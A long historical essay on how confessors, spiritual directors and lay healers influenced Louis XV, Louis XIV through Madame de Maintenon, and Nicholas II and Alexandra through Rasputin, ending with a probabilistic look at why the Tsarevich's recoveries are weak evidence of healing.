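In August 1744 Louis XV was at Metz, near the eastern frontier, on his way to join his army in a war against Austria. His mistress, the duchess of Châteauroux, was with him. According to Tourisme Metz, she lodged in an abbot's residence across the street from the king, and workmen built a covered wooden gallery between the two houses, supposedly to give him easy access to the chapel. Then he fell so ill that he and his doctors thought he would die.

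The history blog *This is Versailles Madame* (2022) credits Louis XV's Jesuit confessor, Father Pérusseau, with the dismissal of the Duchess of Châteauroux, but the pressure came from François de Fitz-James, bishop of Soissons and the king's first almoner, a senior chaplain. Pérusseau heard the king's confession. Fitz-James refused the king the last sacraments while Châteauroux was still in the city, so Louis sent her away. The novelist Alexandre Dumas, in *L'humiliation publique de Louis XV*, stresses that the bishop also wanted a public confession of the king's sexual sins, and Louis apologised for his way of life. Crowds insulted the duchess and her sister on their journey home.

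Few cases meet the influence test so clearly. The king ordered the dismissal at Fitz-James's request, and had shown for five years that he would not have done so otherwise. Under Trent's rules any priest could absolve a dying man, so Louis could in theory have looked for a more lenient one, but he was too ill and too frightened to try. Fitz-James, a committed Jansenist, got from the king in a few days what a series of Jesuit confessors had failed to get.

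Louis recovered from his illness, felt humiliated, and took the duchess back that autumn. She demanded that he banish Fitz-James, but she died in December before he had done it. The bishop kept his position for a few more years, until he clashed with the next great mistress, Madame de Pompadour. In March 1748 the king ordered him to live in his diocese.

Louis again went without absolution for most of the next thirty years. When he was dying of smallpox in 1774, he sent his last mistress, Madame du Barry, away from Versailles before he confessed. He acted out of fear of death both times, and priests could do little to influence him through that fear in the years between.

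### The end of the Jesuits in France

The Jesuits' final defeat in France began with the bankruptcy of Antoine Lavalette, the head of their mission in Martinique. He had run up huge debts in trade, and his creditors sued the whole order. The case reached the Parlement of Paris, where Jansenists had many allies. In 1761 the judges used it to examine the order's rules, and one of them, the abbé Chauvelin, published fierce attacks on those rules.

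Louis XV asked his bishops for their opinion of the Jesuits, and they delivered it on 31 December 1761. Barbier's diary of Paris news, *Chronique de la Régence ou du Regne de Louis XV (1762)*, records talk that Cardinal de Luynes and forty-four other bishops considered the Jesuits very useful and found no fault with their teaching or conduct. Fitz-James, the bishop of Soissons, had sent his opinion separately. In 1762 he called for the order's suppression in a pastoral letter, which the pope condemned in April 1763.

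The Parlement ignored most of the bishops and ordered the Society dissolved in August 1762. Louis XV had hoped to save the Jesuits by reforming them, but he had just lost a ruinous war and needed the judges to register new taxes. In November 1764 he abolished the order throughout France by royal edict. Coton's friendship with Henry IV had helped to bring the Jesuits back in 1603. Louis XV also had a Jesuit confessor, whom he replaced with a secular priest when he dissolved the order.

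## Madame de Maintenon and her spiritual directors, 1680–1715

Unlike his confessors, Madame de Maintenon saw Louis XIV almost every day for more than thirty years, though she held no office in the Church and could not absolve anyone. Her own priests advised her about her soul and, increasingly, about the king's. A priest she trusted could therefore hope to reach Louis without going through La Chaise.

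### From governess to wife

Françoise d'Aubigné came from a ruined noble family. She was born in 1635 in a hovel outside the prison at Niort, where her father was serving a sentence for murder. At sixteen she married Paul Scarron, a playwright crippled by arthritis, and learned to be good company in the Paris salons. She was a poor widow by 1669, when her old friend Madame de Montespan, Louis XIV's mistress, hired her to bring up the couple's illegitimate children in secret. Louis at first thought her affected but came to like her conversation and her fondness for the children. In 1674 he brought her to court and gave her 200,000 livres to buy the estate of Maintenon.

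She planned to retire there in 1679. Louis kept her at court by creating a post for her in the household of his son's wife, and courtiers were soon timing his visits to her room. The letter-writer Madame de Sévigné heard that the two talked from six in the evening until ten. She thought Maintenon had introduced the king to conversation "without restraint or chicanery".

Maintenon disapproved of Louis's adultery. By the summer of 1680 people were crediting her with sending him back to the queen, and he took no new mistress after 1681. While La Chaise could tell him to give up his mistresses, Maintenon also gave him somewhere else to spend his evenings. Bryant thinks she changed his behaviour by steady encouragement rather than pressure, and that Louis, by then in his forties, was ready to change.

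The queen died in July 1683, and Louis secretly married Maintenon within months. No record of the wedding survives, and sources differ on its date. Catholic Answers and Bryant's 2001 thesis place it early in 1684. Bryant's later study of her part in policy towards the Protestants, *Hacer la vista gorda*, moves it to October 1683, and Zaleski's *A real life Cinderella or scheming social climber* (2025) also favours that autumn. There is little doubt that they married. Some of the best evidence is in letters written in 1697 by her spiritual director, Paul Godet des Marais. In one, he praised her to Louis as a woman devoted to the glory and salvation of "her husband".

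In 1686 Louis nearly died of an anal fistula, and Maintenon stayed close to him through months of illness and surgery. He came to rely on her judgement as well as her company. He used to tell her that popes were called "Your Holiness" and kings "Your Majesty", but that she should be called "Your Firmness".

### State business in her room

Louis usually visited Maintenon between dinner and supper and brought his work with him. From 1689 she attended some of his meetings with ministers. The habit became much more important after July 1691, when Louvois, the war minister, died and Louis took over much of his work. The marquis de Dangeau, a courtier who kept a journal, noted that the king now worked three or four more hours a day. The king spent many evenings in her room with Louis de Pontchartrain, who ran the finances and the navy, or with Louvois's inexperienced son. In December 1692 a council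 of war met there.

According to Voltaire, who had read many of her letters, Maintenon read or did needlework while the men talked, and often appeared to know nothing about the business. She certainly heard a great deal, but in October 1691 she had to explain to a friend, the duchess of Ventadour, why she had not passed on a request about a Church post. She wrote that La Chaise was touchy about such things and that the king would have asked what business it was of the ladies. Two years later she dropped another friend's cause because it had become an affair of state. Bryant points out that she could do less about government even as she learned more about it, because Louis was determined to make the decisions himself.

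By 1700 Louis XIV was older and less sure of himself. That November he held councils in Madame de Maintenon's apartment on whether to accept the Spanish throne for his grandson, and according to Bryant, she regularly took part in council discussions from then on. During the long war that followed, ministers, generals and ambassadors came to her rooms to consult her or ask for her help with the king.

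### Gobelin, Fénelon and Godet

Maintenon's first director at court was the abbé Gobelin, a friend from her years in Paris. As she rose, he became timid and deferential. On 1 July 1686 she begged him to write to her without ceremony. She told him that her favour had put everyone else at her feet, but that it must not have that effect on the man in charge of her conscience. She asked where she would find the truth, if not in him. Bellarmine had warned that a confessor must never behave like a courtier, but Gobelin had to be told this by his own penitent. He did not improve, and she began to look elsewhere.

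Madame de Maintenon met François de Fénelon, a brilliant priest with strong views on education and the king's wars, in about 1688. He did not flatter her. In a long letter he listed her faults and then the king's. He wrote that Louis acted less on settled principles than on the impressions he got from the people around him. He therefore advised her to surround the king with reliable people, and above all to increase the influence of two devout dukes, Beauvillier and Chevreuse. She should open the king's heart little by little, without nagging or plotting.

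Fénelon told Madame de Maintenon never to push herself into affairs of state, but to learn about them and act when Providence gave her an opening. He said it would be a sin to miss a chance to do good. This advice was as hard to apply as Acquaviva's rule about politics, and it made influencing the king a matter of conscience for her. He also advised her to have one guide for her soul but to consult several people about worldly matters. This was sensible and close to the distinction between emotional and competence trust, but he gave the advice in a letter of spiritual direction in which he also told her which dukes to promote.

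By August 1689 Louis had put Beauvillier in charge of his grandsons' upbringing and made Fénelon tutor to the eldest, the duke of Burgundy. Bryant finds the coincidence "almost conclusive" evidence that Maintenon had acted on the letter. But the letter is undated, and Jean Orcibal, the editor of Fénelon's correspondence, tentatively put it in January 1690, after the appointments. Bryant prefers January 1689, partly because the appointments followed, which is circular reasoning. The letter is much better evidence of what Fénelon wanted Maintenon to do than that she did it.

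Godet des Marais gradually replaced Fénelon as Madame de Maintenon's spiritual adviser. Bryant gives both 1690 and the middle of the decade as the start of Godet's direction, so Maintenon was probably taking advice from both men for some years. Louis had never seen Godet when he made him bishop of Chartres in 1690. In November 1691 Godet, whom the king still hardly knew, suggested that Maintenon get her husband to pray with her when he was free and in the right mood. Godet recommended short, very simple prayers to suit the king's poor concentration.

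In a letter to Louis-Antoine de Noailles on 27 December 1695, Maintenon described a conversation with Louis about religious reading. She had told him a story about Saint Augustine, which he enjoyed, and then asked why he never wanted them to read religious books together. She suspected that La Chaise was against it, but Louis replied that La Chaise had proposed it. Fénelon had hoped to reach Louis through her, and she had read his writings to the king. She reminded Louis that he had pressed her to do so, had prayed with her and had made a general confession, only to drop it all within twenty-four hours. He answered that he was not a man to keep things up. "What a misfortune," she wrote, if the king himself was afraid of her speaking to him.

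### Madame Guyon at Saint-Cyr

The school at Saint-Cyr, near Versailles, was Maintenon's great project. It opened in 1686 to educate 250 daughters of poor nobles, and Louis spent 1.4 million livres on the building. Maintenon wrote many of the school's rules herself.

The books of Jeanne Guyon, a widow, were among those that became popular there. Her best-known title promised a short and very easy way of praying that everyone could practise and that led to high perfection. Guyon taught that people should stop reciting and reasoning, grow quiet, and give up their own will to God. In time they might love God so purely that they wanted nothing for themselves, not even heaven. Fénelon found this beautiful. Critics asked why someone in such a state would bother to resist temptation, do penance or obey a superior. Rome had condemned similar teaching by the Spanish priest Miguel de Molinos in 1687,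 and opponents called it Quietism.

Early in 1693 one of the school's confessors warned Godet that something was wrong. Godet watched the girls, disliked what he saw and told Maintenon. Suspicion fell on Guyon and on Madame de La Maisonfort, a disobedient member of the community who was said to be Guyon's relative. A later superior of the house claimed that Maintenon had not read Guyon before 1692. This may be true, but Maintenon had been taking direction from Fénelon, who had absorbed some of Guyon's teaching into his own.

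On Fénelon's advice, Maintenon asked Bossuet to examine Guyon's books. She also wrote privately to Noailles, then bishop of Châlons, asking him to leave his answer undated and keep it secret. He replied in July 1694 that the books seemed pious but revived errors the Church had condemned centuries before. That month Bossuet, Noailles and Louis Tronson, a superior at the seminary of Saint-Sulpice, began a series of conferences at Issy, outside Paris.

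Maintenon was reasonable to consult several theologians as a check on a director she loved. But she chose them herself and kept the matter from Harlay, the archbishop of Paris, who had the right to judge it. She persuaded Louis that Harlay would only make a scandal of it, but didn't tell the king how many of her friends admired Guyon. Harlay found out anyway and condemned two of Guyon's books that October.

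In March 1695 the examiners signed thirty-four articles on prayer, which did not clearly condemn Guyon's works. Fénelon signed too, apparently more out of respect for his colleagues than agreement. A month earlier Louis had made him archbishop of Cambrai, with Maintenon's encouragement. The promotion was prestigious, but it required him to spend nine months of the year away from court. In December the government imprisoned Guyon at Vincennes. Maintenon had kept her name out of the affair, and Louis still did not know how closely it touched his family.

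### Maintenon drops Fénelon

The arrangement failed because Fénelon would not abandon Guyon. Maintenon argued with him in October 1696, "but very gently", and wrote afterwards that she wished she were as faithful to her duties as he was to his friend. In January 1697 he published *Explication des maximes des saints*, a defence of the mystics. Pontchartrain and the archbishop of Reims then told Louis that people with suspect beliefs were educating his grandsons. Louis was furious and blamed Maintenon and Beauvillier.

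Maintenon told Noailles in February that God perhaps wanted to humble the great mind of Fénelon, who had relied too much on his own judgment. Bryant thinks she broke with him from political necessity rather than dislike, since the king's wife could not stay close to an archbishop defending doubtful doctrine. In July Louis asked the pope to judge the book. The king also confined Fénelon to his diocese and forbade him to go to Rome to defend himself. Innocent XII condemned the book in March 1699.

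She was harder on Fénelon's friends. In May 1698 she told Noailles that she had asked the king to remove the people around the young princes. She complained that these people had accepted her trust without trusting her in return, and had used her friendship and influence to establish a new religion at court. She especially blamed Beauvillier, who had chosen them, but Louis kept him. A month later Bossuet published an account of the affair that amused the court and revived the king's anger at her for letting Fénelon become an archbishop. She wrote that all the pain of the affair had to fall on her.

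Godet had already tried to help by writing to Louis in November 1697 that Maintenon would never deceive him unless someone had first deceived her. Godet may have believed this. But in August 1695 she had told Noailles that it was sometimes necessary to deceive the king in order to serve him, and she had hidden the Guyon affair from Louis for years.

Maintenon recovered quickly. In September 1698 Louis publicly honoured her at a great military review at Compiègne, and the next month he gave her niece wedding presents worth more than 800,000 livres. Fénelon never returned to favour, but Maintenon copied some of his letters of direction, along with Godet's, into small private books. The letter in which Fénelon told her to surround the king with reliable people survives in her copy.

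### An archbishop, a minister and a memorandum

Harlay died on 6 August 1695, and Louis named Noailles archbishop of Paris on the 19th. Maintenon badly wanted Noailles in the post. She hoped to improve the quality of bishops and weaken La Chaise's hold on appointments, and needed an ally in Paris. When Noailles hesitated, she reminded him that he was young and healthy, and that the king's salvation was at stake. Dangeau records that Noailles refused twice before Louis ordered him to accept.

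Madame de Maintenon's influence was probably decisive in Louis's choice of Noailles. The king had never met Noailles and, apart from her recommendation, had little reason to prefer him to bishops he knew. Louis might still have thought of him without her, because Noailles was already a bishop of high rank with a good reputation, and his brother was a marshal who had just won a campaign in Catalonia.

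Madame de Maintenon could influence Church appointments but did not control them. She asked Noailles for a list of good bishops so that she could support them, but Louis went on consulting La Chaise. At Christmas 1695 she begged for the bishopric of Châlons for Noailles's brother and got it, but Langres went to a man she had heard lacked piety. The next year Louis invited her to find a good confessor for the new duchess of Burgundy. She consulted Noailles, but the king appointed a different Jesuit.

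Her part in the rise of Michel Chamillart is harder to judge. In 1694 she had him draw up budgets for Saint-Cyr and for the whole kingdom. He proposed cutting naval spending from twenty-two million livres to eight, and admitted that Pontchartrain, the navy minister, would not like it. The government moved from large fleets towards privateering, but Vauban, the king's expert on fortresses, had recommended the same thing, and money was short. Louis made Chamillart head of finances in 1699 and war minister in 1701.

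Maintenon had been promoting Chamillart for five years by then, so she could not simply have him appointed. Louis also knew Chamillart himself, having discussed the defence of the frontier with him at length in June 1695. The historian Ernest Lavisse thought Louis gave the war ministry to an inexperienced man because he wanted to be his own war minister. Bryant replies that the king trusted both Maintenon's candidate and his own ability, and that 1701 was no time to appoint an inept adviser. Maintenon made Chamillart a candidate, but Louis had his own reasons for choosing him, so she deserves less credit for his appointment than for Noailles's.

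She also gave advice on policy. After the peace of 1697, Louis had to decide what to do about the many Protestants who had converted only under force. Vauban had sent Maintenon a memorandum that called for restoring the Edict of Nantes, and she drafted a reply. In Bryant's account of the reply, she opposed restoration because it would make the crown look weak and reward disobedience. She wanted officials to keep taking Protestant children from their parents for a Catholic education. But she opposed dragging the bodies of dead Protestants through the streets and forcing adults to take the sacraments, and she thought officials should overlook absences from mass.

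Her two closest clerical advisers disagreed. Godet wanted severity and cited the medieval crusade against the Albigensian heretics, while Noailles wanted gentleness. Her draft took a position somewhere between theirs. In October 1698 she told Noailles that the question was so difficult and obscure that she dared to make only general remarks. Many of her suggestions appeared in royal declarations that winter. But Louis had also consulted twenty-five bishops and nine intendants, the crown's provincial administrators. Several of them had made the same proposals, so he could have reached this policy without her.

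### How much power did she have?

Maintenon's enemies thought she had almost complete influence over Louis XIV. The duchess of Orléans, the king's German sister-in-law, blamed her for the persecution of the Protestants, heavy taxes and scarce grain, and concluded that "she ruined and confused everything". Saint-Simon alleged that she had been running the country since 1699. Both despised Maintenon's birth and resented her favour with the king, and neither attended the meetings in her room. In 1688 the duchess still had not been able to find out whether Louis and Maintenon were married. Their accounts are useful evidence of what courtiers believed and feared, but poor evidence of how Louis made decisions.

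In the 1750s Laurent Angliviel de La Beaumelle made matters worse by publishing a popular edition of Maintenon's letters in which he had altered genuine ones and invented others to show her as the evil genius behind the throne. Voltaire attacked the edition, and La Beaumelle spent a year in the Bastille, but historians kept using it until Théophile Lavallée compared it with the originals in the nineteenth century. Like the *Monita*, the forgeries were convincing because they matched what people already thought.

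Maintenon repeatedly told papal ambassadors and others that the king disliked hearing state affairs from anyone but his ministers, which was a convenient thing to tell people who wanted favours. She also knew that strangers might open her letters, so she used numbers in place of important names. She and Louis had her most intimate papers burnt. But she made similar complaints to Noailles, with whom she was openly scheming and had no reason to pretend, so she was probably telling the truth when she told him that Louis would not talk to her about religion.

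Until recently most French historians accepted a version of Maintenon's own account, in which she cared about Saint-Cyr and the king's soul and had little to do with politics. Bryant disagrees, calling her "a collaborator rather than a conspirator" and arguing that Louis increasingly needed someone to share the work of ruling. In *Queen of Versailles* he goes further, describing an ageing king who required her at meetings every day and relied on her advice about appointments and policy. The University of Chichester's announcement of the book, *Chichester academic's book reveals untold history*, reports his view that she was queen in all but name.

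Bryant has much better evidence than Saint-Simon had, because he worked from thousands of Maintenon's letters, many unpublished, including exchanges with ministers, generals and popes. They show that she knew a lot about government and that important people constantly asked for her help. But a petitioner's letter proves only that the writer thought she had influence. Bryant also admits that ministers rarely mention her in their own correspondence. He attributes this to her secret position and the government's habit of opening mail, which is plausible, though some ministers may have found her less important than the petitioners did.

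Bryant makes a strong case that she took part in government, especially after 1700. It is harder to show what Louis would have done without her, and Bryant accepts that controversy and failure often outweighed her successes. Noailles was her clearest success until he refused to accept *Unigenitus*, which made him one of her failures.

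## How Nicholas II and Alexandra came to believe in Rasputin, 1901–1912

Nicholas II of Russia and his wife, Alexandra, trusted two laymen in much the same way that Madame de Maintenon had trusted her directors, who were trained priests and answered to the Church. The first was a French healer known as Monsieur Philippe, and the second was Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant. Neither could give absolution, but Philippe promised the couple a son, and Rasputin later seemed able to keep their son alive.

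### A couple under pressure

Nicholas became emperor in November 1894 and married Alexandra, a German princess and granddaughter of Queen Victoria, later that month. Under Russian law a daughter could inherit the throne only if the family had no eligible men left. The couple's first three children were girls. *Alexei Nikolaevich, Tsarevich of Russia* (Sobczak, 2011) reports that after the third birth, in 1899, Nicholas was so upset that he took a long walk in the park before going in to see the baby.

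In 1900 Nicholas caught typhoid in the Crimea, and ministers discussed who should succeed him if he died. Alexandra, who was pregnant again, resented the talk. She kept nearly everyone out of the sickroom, and the minister of the court spent most of his visits behind a screen, unable to speak to the emperor. Alexander Mossolov, a court official whose memories of her appear in Alexander Palace's *The Empress Alexandra Feodorovna*, recalls that she called the illness "my personal business". She later took the same view of her son's illness.

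Alexandra had few people to confide in. *Dominic Lieven on Nicholas and Alexandra* describes a shy, earnest woman who danced badly and whose French failed her under stress, in a society that prized wit and luxury. Mossolov adds that she snubbed older ladies who offered advice, and found herself "almost without a friend". When a courtier suggested that she and Nicholas see more people, she replied, "Why? So as to hear still more lies?"

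The couple lived mostly at Tsarskoe Selo, a small palace town fifteen miles south of St Petersburg. After the revolution of 1905 they gave up grand court entertainments as unsuitable to the times. Baroness Sophie Buxhoeveden, one of Alexandra's ladies-in-waiting, writes in Alexander Palace's *On the Standart, 1905-1912* that they were wrong not to hold informal receptions for politicians instead.

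Nicholas and Alexandra distrusted educated officials and idealised peasants. Alexandra, who had converted from Lutheranism to Orthodoxy to marry, believed that an uneducated person could find religious truth by instinct because nobody else's teaching got in the way. Ashton's *God in All Things* traces this belief through her letters and reading, and points out that the couple were looking for holy guides before their son was born. His illness secured Rasputin's position with them, but it does not explain why they turned to a peasant preacher.

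### Monsieur Philippe

Philippe came from Lyons, had studied some medicine and treated his patients by prayer. Alexandra heard of him through Militsa and Anastasia, Montenegrin princesses who had married into the Romanov family. Sobczak dates Alexandra's first treatments to 1900, while Buxhoeveden, in Alexander Palace's *A Mother's Agony*, says she met him "as early as 1901". Nicholas's mother wanted Philippe sent away, but Nicholas could not refuse his wife.

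Philippe assured Alexandra that the stars guaranteed a boy, but in 1901 she had a fourth daughter. He promised a son again in 1902, and she believed she was pregnant. That September a court bulletin announced that her hopes had been disappointed.

A few weeks before the bulletin, Nicholas sailed to meet the German emperor, Wilhelm II. In a letter to him, printed in *Alexandras letter to Nicholas year 1902* (2019), Alexandra regretted that he had to go alone but took comfort that "our dear Friend" would be near him and help him answer Wilhelm's questions. "How unbearable all would be without Him," she added. The friend was Philippe, whom she seems to have expected to help in spirit rather than in person.

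Alexandra had first wanted Philippe's help in conceiving a son, and by July 1902 she was relying on him in diplomacy. Nothing in the letter suggests that he knew anything about German policy. Nor is the letter evidence that he advised Nicholas on the talks or that Nicholas listened. The only definite advice in it, that Nicholas should be friendly but severe so that Wilhelm would respect him, was Alexandra's own.

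Philippe had been wrong twice, but he had taught Alexandra that she would always find teachers to strengthen her faith if she submitted to Providence and strove for spirituality. Douglas Smith, a historian and biographer of Rasputin, told Maclean's that Philippe also promised her another friend after him. If he did, his departure could have looked like the first part of a prophecy coming true.

The couple kept looking for holy help. They turned to Dmitri, a "holy fool" whom believers revered for his strange behaviour, and to Daria Osipova, an epileptic whom the grand duchesses proclaimed a prophet. They also prayed for days at the grave of Serafim of Sarov, a hermit whose canonisation they had promoted. In August 1904 Alexandra finally had a son, Alexei, and Nicholas credited Serafim. The birth gave the couple reason to think they had been right to seek such help, even though one healer had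 failed them.

The court had criticised Alexandra's interest in Philippe, and she expected it to object even more strongly to a peasant, so she tried to hide Rasputin's visits. She failed because the police recorded the name of everyone who entered the palace. Her secrecy only made people more curious.

### A starets with no church office

Rasputin's admirers called him a starets, which Buxhoeveden explains was a layman who renounced the world and lived like a monk without joining an order. Peasants went to such men for advice and prayers, and often respected them more than the village priest. A starets could urge people to repent and prepare them for confession, but only a priest could absolve them.

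Rasputin was not a typical starets. He was born in 1869 in the Siberian village of Pokrovskoe, and had a wife and three children. A starets was usually an old man, so Rasputin pretended to be older, as the historian Orlando Figes notes in a review of Smith's biography for The New York Review of Books. After a religious conversion in the 1890s, he spent years walking between monasteries. His village priest accused him of belonging to the khlysty, an outlawed sect that supposedly treated sin as a step towards redemption. Investigators looked into the charge several times but never proved it.

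Rasputin owed whatever standing he had in the Church to the clergymen who recommended him. The most useful was Feofan, the imperial family's confessor, whom he met in St Petersburg. Nicholas asked Feofan's opinion, and Feofan reportedly advised him to receive Rasputin. Buxhoeveden remarks that, to an Orthodox believer, no layman's judgement could compare with a confessor's.

Militsa, who had helped bring Philippe to court, introduced Rasputin to Nicholas and Alexandra. *The death of Rasputin* (Byard, 2024) dates their first meeting to 1 November 1905. Buxhoeveden puts it in July 1906, perhaps because she mistook a later visit for the first. By her account, Rasputin came only three or four times a year at first. He treated the couple with a peasant's respect but spoke to Nicholas as bluntly as to a commoner, and he showed them only his good side.

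Outside the palace Rasputin drank and, by many reports, seduced women who came to him for guidance. Feofan turned against him, as did Bishop Hermogen of Saratov, another early supporter. Militsa and her sister warned Alexandra about Rasputin and lost her friendship. Alexandra decided that intriguers had influenced them all, and she dismissed Feofan's opinion even though his support had helped to get Rasputin into the palace.

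Nicholas at least had the police investigate. One report placed Rasputin in St Petersburg when he had been at Tsarskoe Selo, and Nicholas took this one mistake as proof that the whole report was false. Buxhoeveden, who was devoted to Alexandra, thought the main charges were probably true.

Alexandra knew something of Rasputin's behaviour. According to Ashton, she commissioned a book on Russia's holy fools, and when she lent it to a friend she underlined passages explaining that holiness and sexual misconduct often went together. If she believed this, she could hear almost any scandal about Rasputin without losing faith in him.

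### The heir's illness

Alexei had haemophilia, an inherited disorder in which the blood does not clot properly. *Past, present and future of hemophilia* attributes it to a fault in the gene for one of two clotting proteins. People with the severe form have 1% or less of the normal level of that protein in their blood. Alexei inherited the faulty gene from Alexandra, who had inherited it from Queen Victoria through her mother.

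Alexei first bled badly at six weeks old, from the navel, and the bleeding stopped on the third day. Later, any fall could cause painful swellings where blood collected under the skin or in a joint. Doctors had no effective treatment. Two sailors watched over him, and his parents hid the illness for as long as they could, even from servants and tutors. Keeping the secret isolated them further, because they could not explain to outsiders why the household was so anxious or why they valued Rasputin.

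Buxhoeveden writes that the family sent for Rasputin only when Alexei was ill. He would find a fitting line from the Gospels or say a short prayer, and Alexandra would become calm. She thought Alexei improved when Rasputin came. Buxhoeveden's memoirs, published in 1928, give no dates for these early visits, so nobody can compare them with medical notes. The crisis of October 1912 is much better documented, though the accounts disagree on important points.

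### Spala, October 1912

Early that September Alexei, aged eight, hurt himself at an imperial hunting estate in the forest of Białowieża. Buxhoeveden says he was jumping out of a boat. Spiridovitch (1929), who was head of the emperor's security police, says in *Alexis Almost Dies at Spala* that he jumped from the edge of a sunken bath to show his attendant how sailors dived from the imperial yacht. The boy recovered enough to travel to Spala, a hunting lodge in Russian Poland. A bumpy carriage drive there started the bleeding again, and blood collected in his groin.

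Dates for the events at Spala follow the Western calendar, which ran thirteen days ahead of Russia's. The surgeon Sergei Fedorov arrived on 17 October. Two days later Alexei's temperature rose above 39°C. Fedorov would not open the swelling because he expected the operation to cause fatal bleeding. He said the boy's only hope was for his body to reabsorb the blood, and put the chance of this at less than one in a hundred.

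Alexei screamed until he was hoarse, and asked his mother, Alexandra, whether it would stop hurting when he was dead. Her sister Irene, who was staying with them, had lost a son to haemophilia. The court issued its first bulletin on 21 October, and a priest gave the boy the last rites. Alexandra telegraphed Rasputin to ask for his prayers.

In Spiridovitch's version, Rasputin replied that the illness would not be dangerous and that the doctors should not tire the boy. He telegraphed again to say that God had heard his prayers. History of Royal Women's *Tsarevich Alexei* gives a more dramatic version, beginning "The little one will not die." Alexei began to recover, and Spiridovitch writes that from then on nothing could shake Alexandra's faith in Rasputin.

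The sources conflict on when Rasputin's telegram arrived and when Alexei began to recover. Buxhoeveden says Rasputin's answer came in the evening and Alexei was better the next morning, 22 October. But Wanganui Chronicle's *The Czarevitch* (1912) carries a press telegram from Spala, dated 23 October, that still reports a high temperature and a rapid pulse. The Spectator (1912) noted that telegrams from Friday, 25 October, reported a lower temperature. History of Royal Women dates Rasputin's telegram to 13 October, apparently by the Russian calendar, which would make it 26 October in the West. If that is right, the fever was falling before his message arrived.

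The newspaper reports cast doubt on the overnight cure, but they are not conclusive because they depended on guarded bulletins. Many people besides Rasputin were also praying. The household held daily services in a tent, people prayed in churches across Russia, and Alexei took Communion twice. Buxhoeveden thought Alexandra was too humble to credit her own prayers. Alexandra could still have credited the priests' prayers, but she credited Rasputin instead.

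The cure was also incomplete. In early December, the New Zealand Herald's *Tsarewitch's Illness* (1912) reported that Alexei might never recover the use of his left leg. When he was back at Tsarskoe Selo, a Professor Wreden found that he still had a large swelling in the groin and that the leg was in an unnatural position. According to Spiridovitch, Wreden spent about a fortnight playing draughts with the boy and telling him stories until Alexei let him treat the leg. Alexandra objected to the corrective device Wreden prescribed, but he insisted because he did not want a future emperor to be lame.

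Nicholas thanked Wreden, made him an honorary court physician and ended his visits. The family did not call him again before the war. Spiridovitch, who knew one of Wreden's friends and may have heard a flattering version, attributed this to Wreden's "brutal frankness". Wreden had earned competence trust by treating a problem that other doctors had been afraid to discuss with Nicholas, but he still lost his place. Rasputin, who had sent two comforting telegrams, became indispensable.

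### Explaining the recoveries

Coincidence is the simplest explanation. In 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the historian Siobhan Peeling suggests that Rasputin may have arrived several times just as a haemorrhage was stopping on its own. The family sent for him when Alexei was very ill, so if the boy survived, he was likely to improve soon afterwards. Buxhoeveden suspected that Rasputin had informants who told him when to come, but she offers no evidence, and the family's requests could explain the timing without them.

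Alexei had also recovered without Rasputin. The bleeding of 1904 stopped more than a year before his parents met Rasputin, and the first injury of September 1912 was healing before the carriage drive. The best evidence against coincidence is Fedorov's estimate of one in a hundred, but this was a surgeon's guess in an emergency and was not based on similar cases. Wreden found a large swelling weeks later, so Alexei had evidently survived without the full reabsorption that Fedorov thought he needed.

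Smith prefers another explanation, that Rasputin calmed both the boy and his mother. He cites medical research suggesting that anxiety can worsen haemophiliac bleeding, while relaxation reduces blood flow in the smallest vessels and helps healing. The explanation fits Rasputin's visits fairly well, because even sceptical witnesses agreed that he was soothing. It is harder to apply to Spala, where the boy was barely conscious and Rasputin could calm him only through his mother. Figes says the explanation may be right but leaves the question open.

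Some writers have suggested that Rasputin used hypnosis, which might have relaxed Alexei enough to lower his blood pressure. Buxhoeveden, who was defending the family, flatly denied that Rasputin hypnotised or drugged him. In any case, hypnosis cannot explain the most famous recovery, because Rasputin could not have hypnotised the boy by telegram.

Byard mentions another theory, that Rasputin's advice against treatment stopped the doctors from giving Alexei aspirin, a painkiller that makes bleeding worse. Byard cites no record that the boy ever took it. Aspirin's effect on the blood also takes days to wear off, so stopping it could not have caused an overnight recovery. Leaving the swelling alone may have spared Alexei some pain, because he could not bear anyone touching it. But in the long run the lack of medical care seems to have harmed him, and Wreden blamed it for the state of his leg.

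Coincidence, perhaps along with a calming effect, is enough to explain what the witnesses describe. Alexandra understandably credited Rasputin, because she was frightened and saw each recovery at close range.

### How a healer can seem to succeed

Such recoveries are weak evidence that a healer helped. Suppose that eight out of ten severe bleeds ease within two days of their worst point, whatever anyone does. If a family calls a healer at the worst point of every bleed, he will appear to succeed eight times in ten on average, even if he has no effect.

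Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. Suppose the mother starts out 20% confident in a particular theory, that without the healer the bleeding would continue, and that his prayers stop it eight times in ten. The alternative is that he does nothing and bleeds ease by themselves eight times in ten. She calls him, and the bleed eases. Her confidence should now be:

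(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.2

It is still 20%. Further recoveries would not change it, because the two theories predict the same results as long as she always calls him.

Even if she reasons correctly, she will go wrong if she underestimates how often bleeds ease by themselves. Suppose she thinks it happens only one time in ten, an easy mistake beside a screaming child whose surgeon has almost given up hope. The last 0.8 inside the brackets, which stands for natural recovery, then becomes 0.1. One recovery raises her confidence from 20% to 67%, and a second raises it to 94%.

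The healer might instead have a modest effect, raising the recovery rate from eight in ten to nine in ten. Each success would then count slightly in his favour, but less than each failure would count against him. After eight successes and two failures, a mother who began 20% confident that he had this effect should be about 14% confident.

To test whether Rasputin helped, the family would have needed to know how often Alexei's bleeds eased without him. They could have tossed a coin at the worst point of each bleed, sent for him only on heads, and compared how many bleeds eased within two days in each group, though no mother in Alexandra's position would have agreed to this. If he had prayed without their knowledge, they could also have separated the effect of his prayers from the comfort of his presence. Reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of bleeds that eased would have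 taken about 200 bleeds in each group, so they would have had to include other patients.

She might not have accepted a bad result either. Buxhoeveden once told her about children who died of diphtheria because their parents relied on a faith healer instead of a doctor. Alexandra answered that the parents "did not pray hard enough". Adam Contzen, the Bavarian confessor, had reasoned similarly when he blamed Catholic defeats on the sins of the clergy.

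### What Nicholas wanted to hear

Nicholas was less credulous than his wife and accepted Rasputin partly to keep peace at home. Smith reports that he told his prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, "better ten Rasputins than one of the empress's hysterical fits". Before Spala, Nicholas could evidently still do without Rasputin for a while. Earlier in 1912, Stolypin's successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, persuaded him to send Rasputin back to Siberia temporarily because the scandal was damaging the monarchy.

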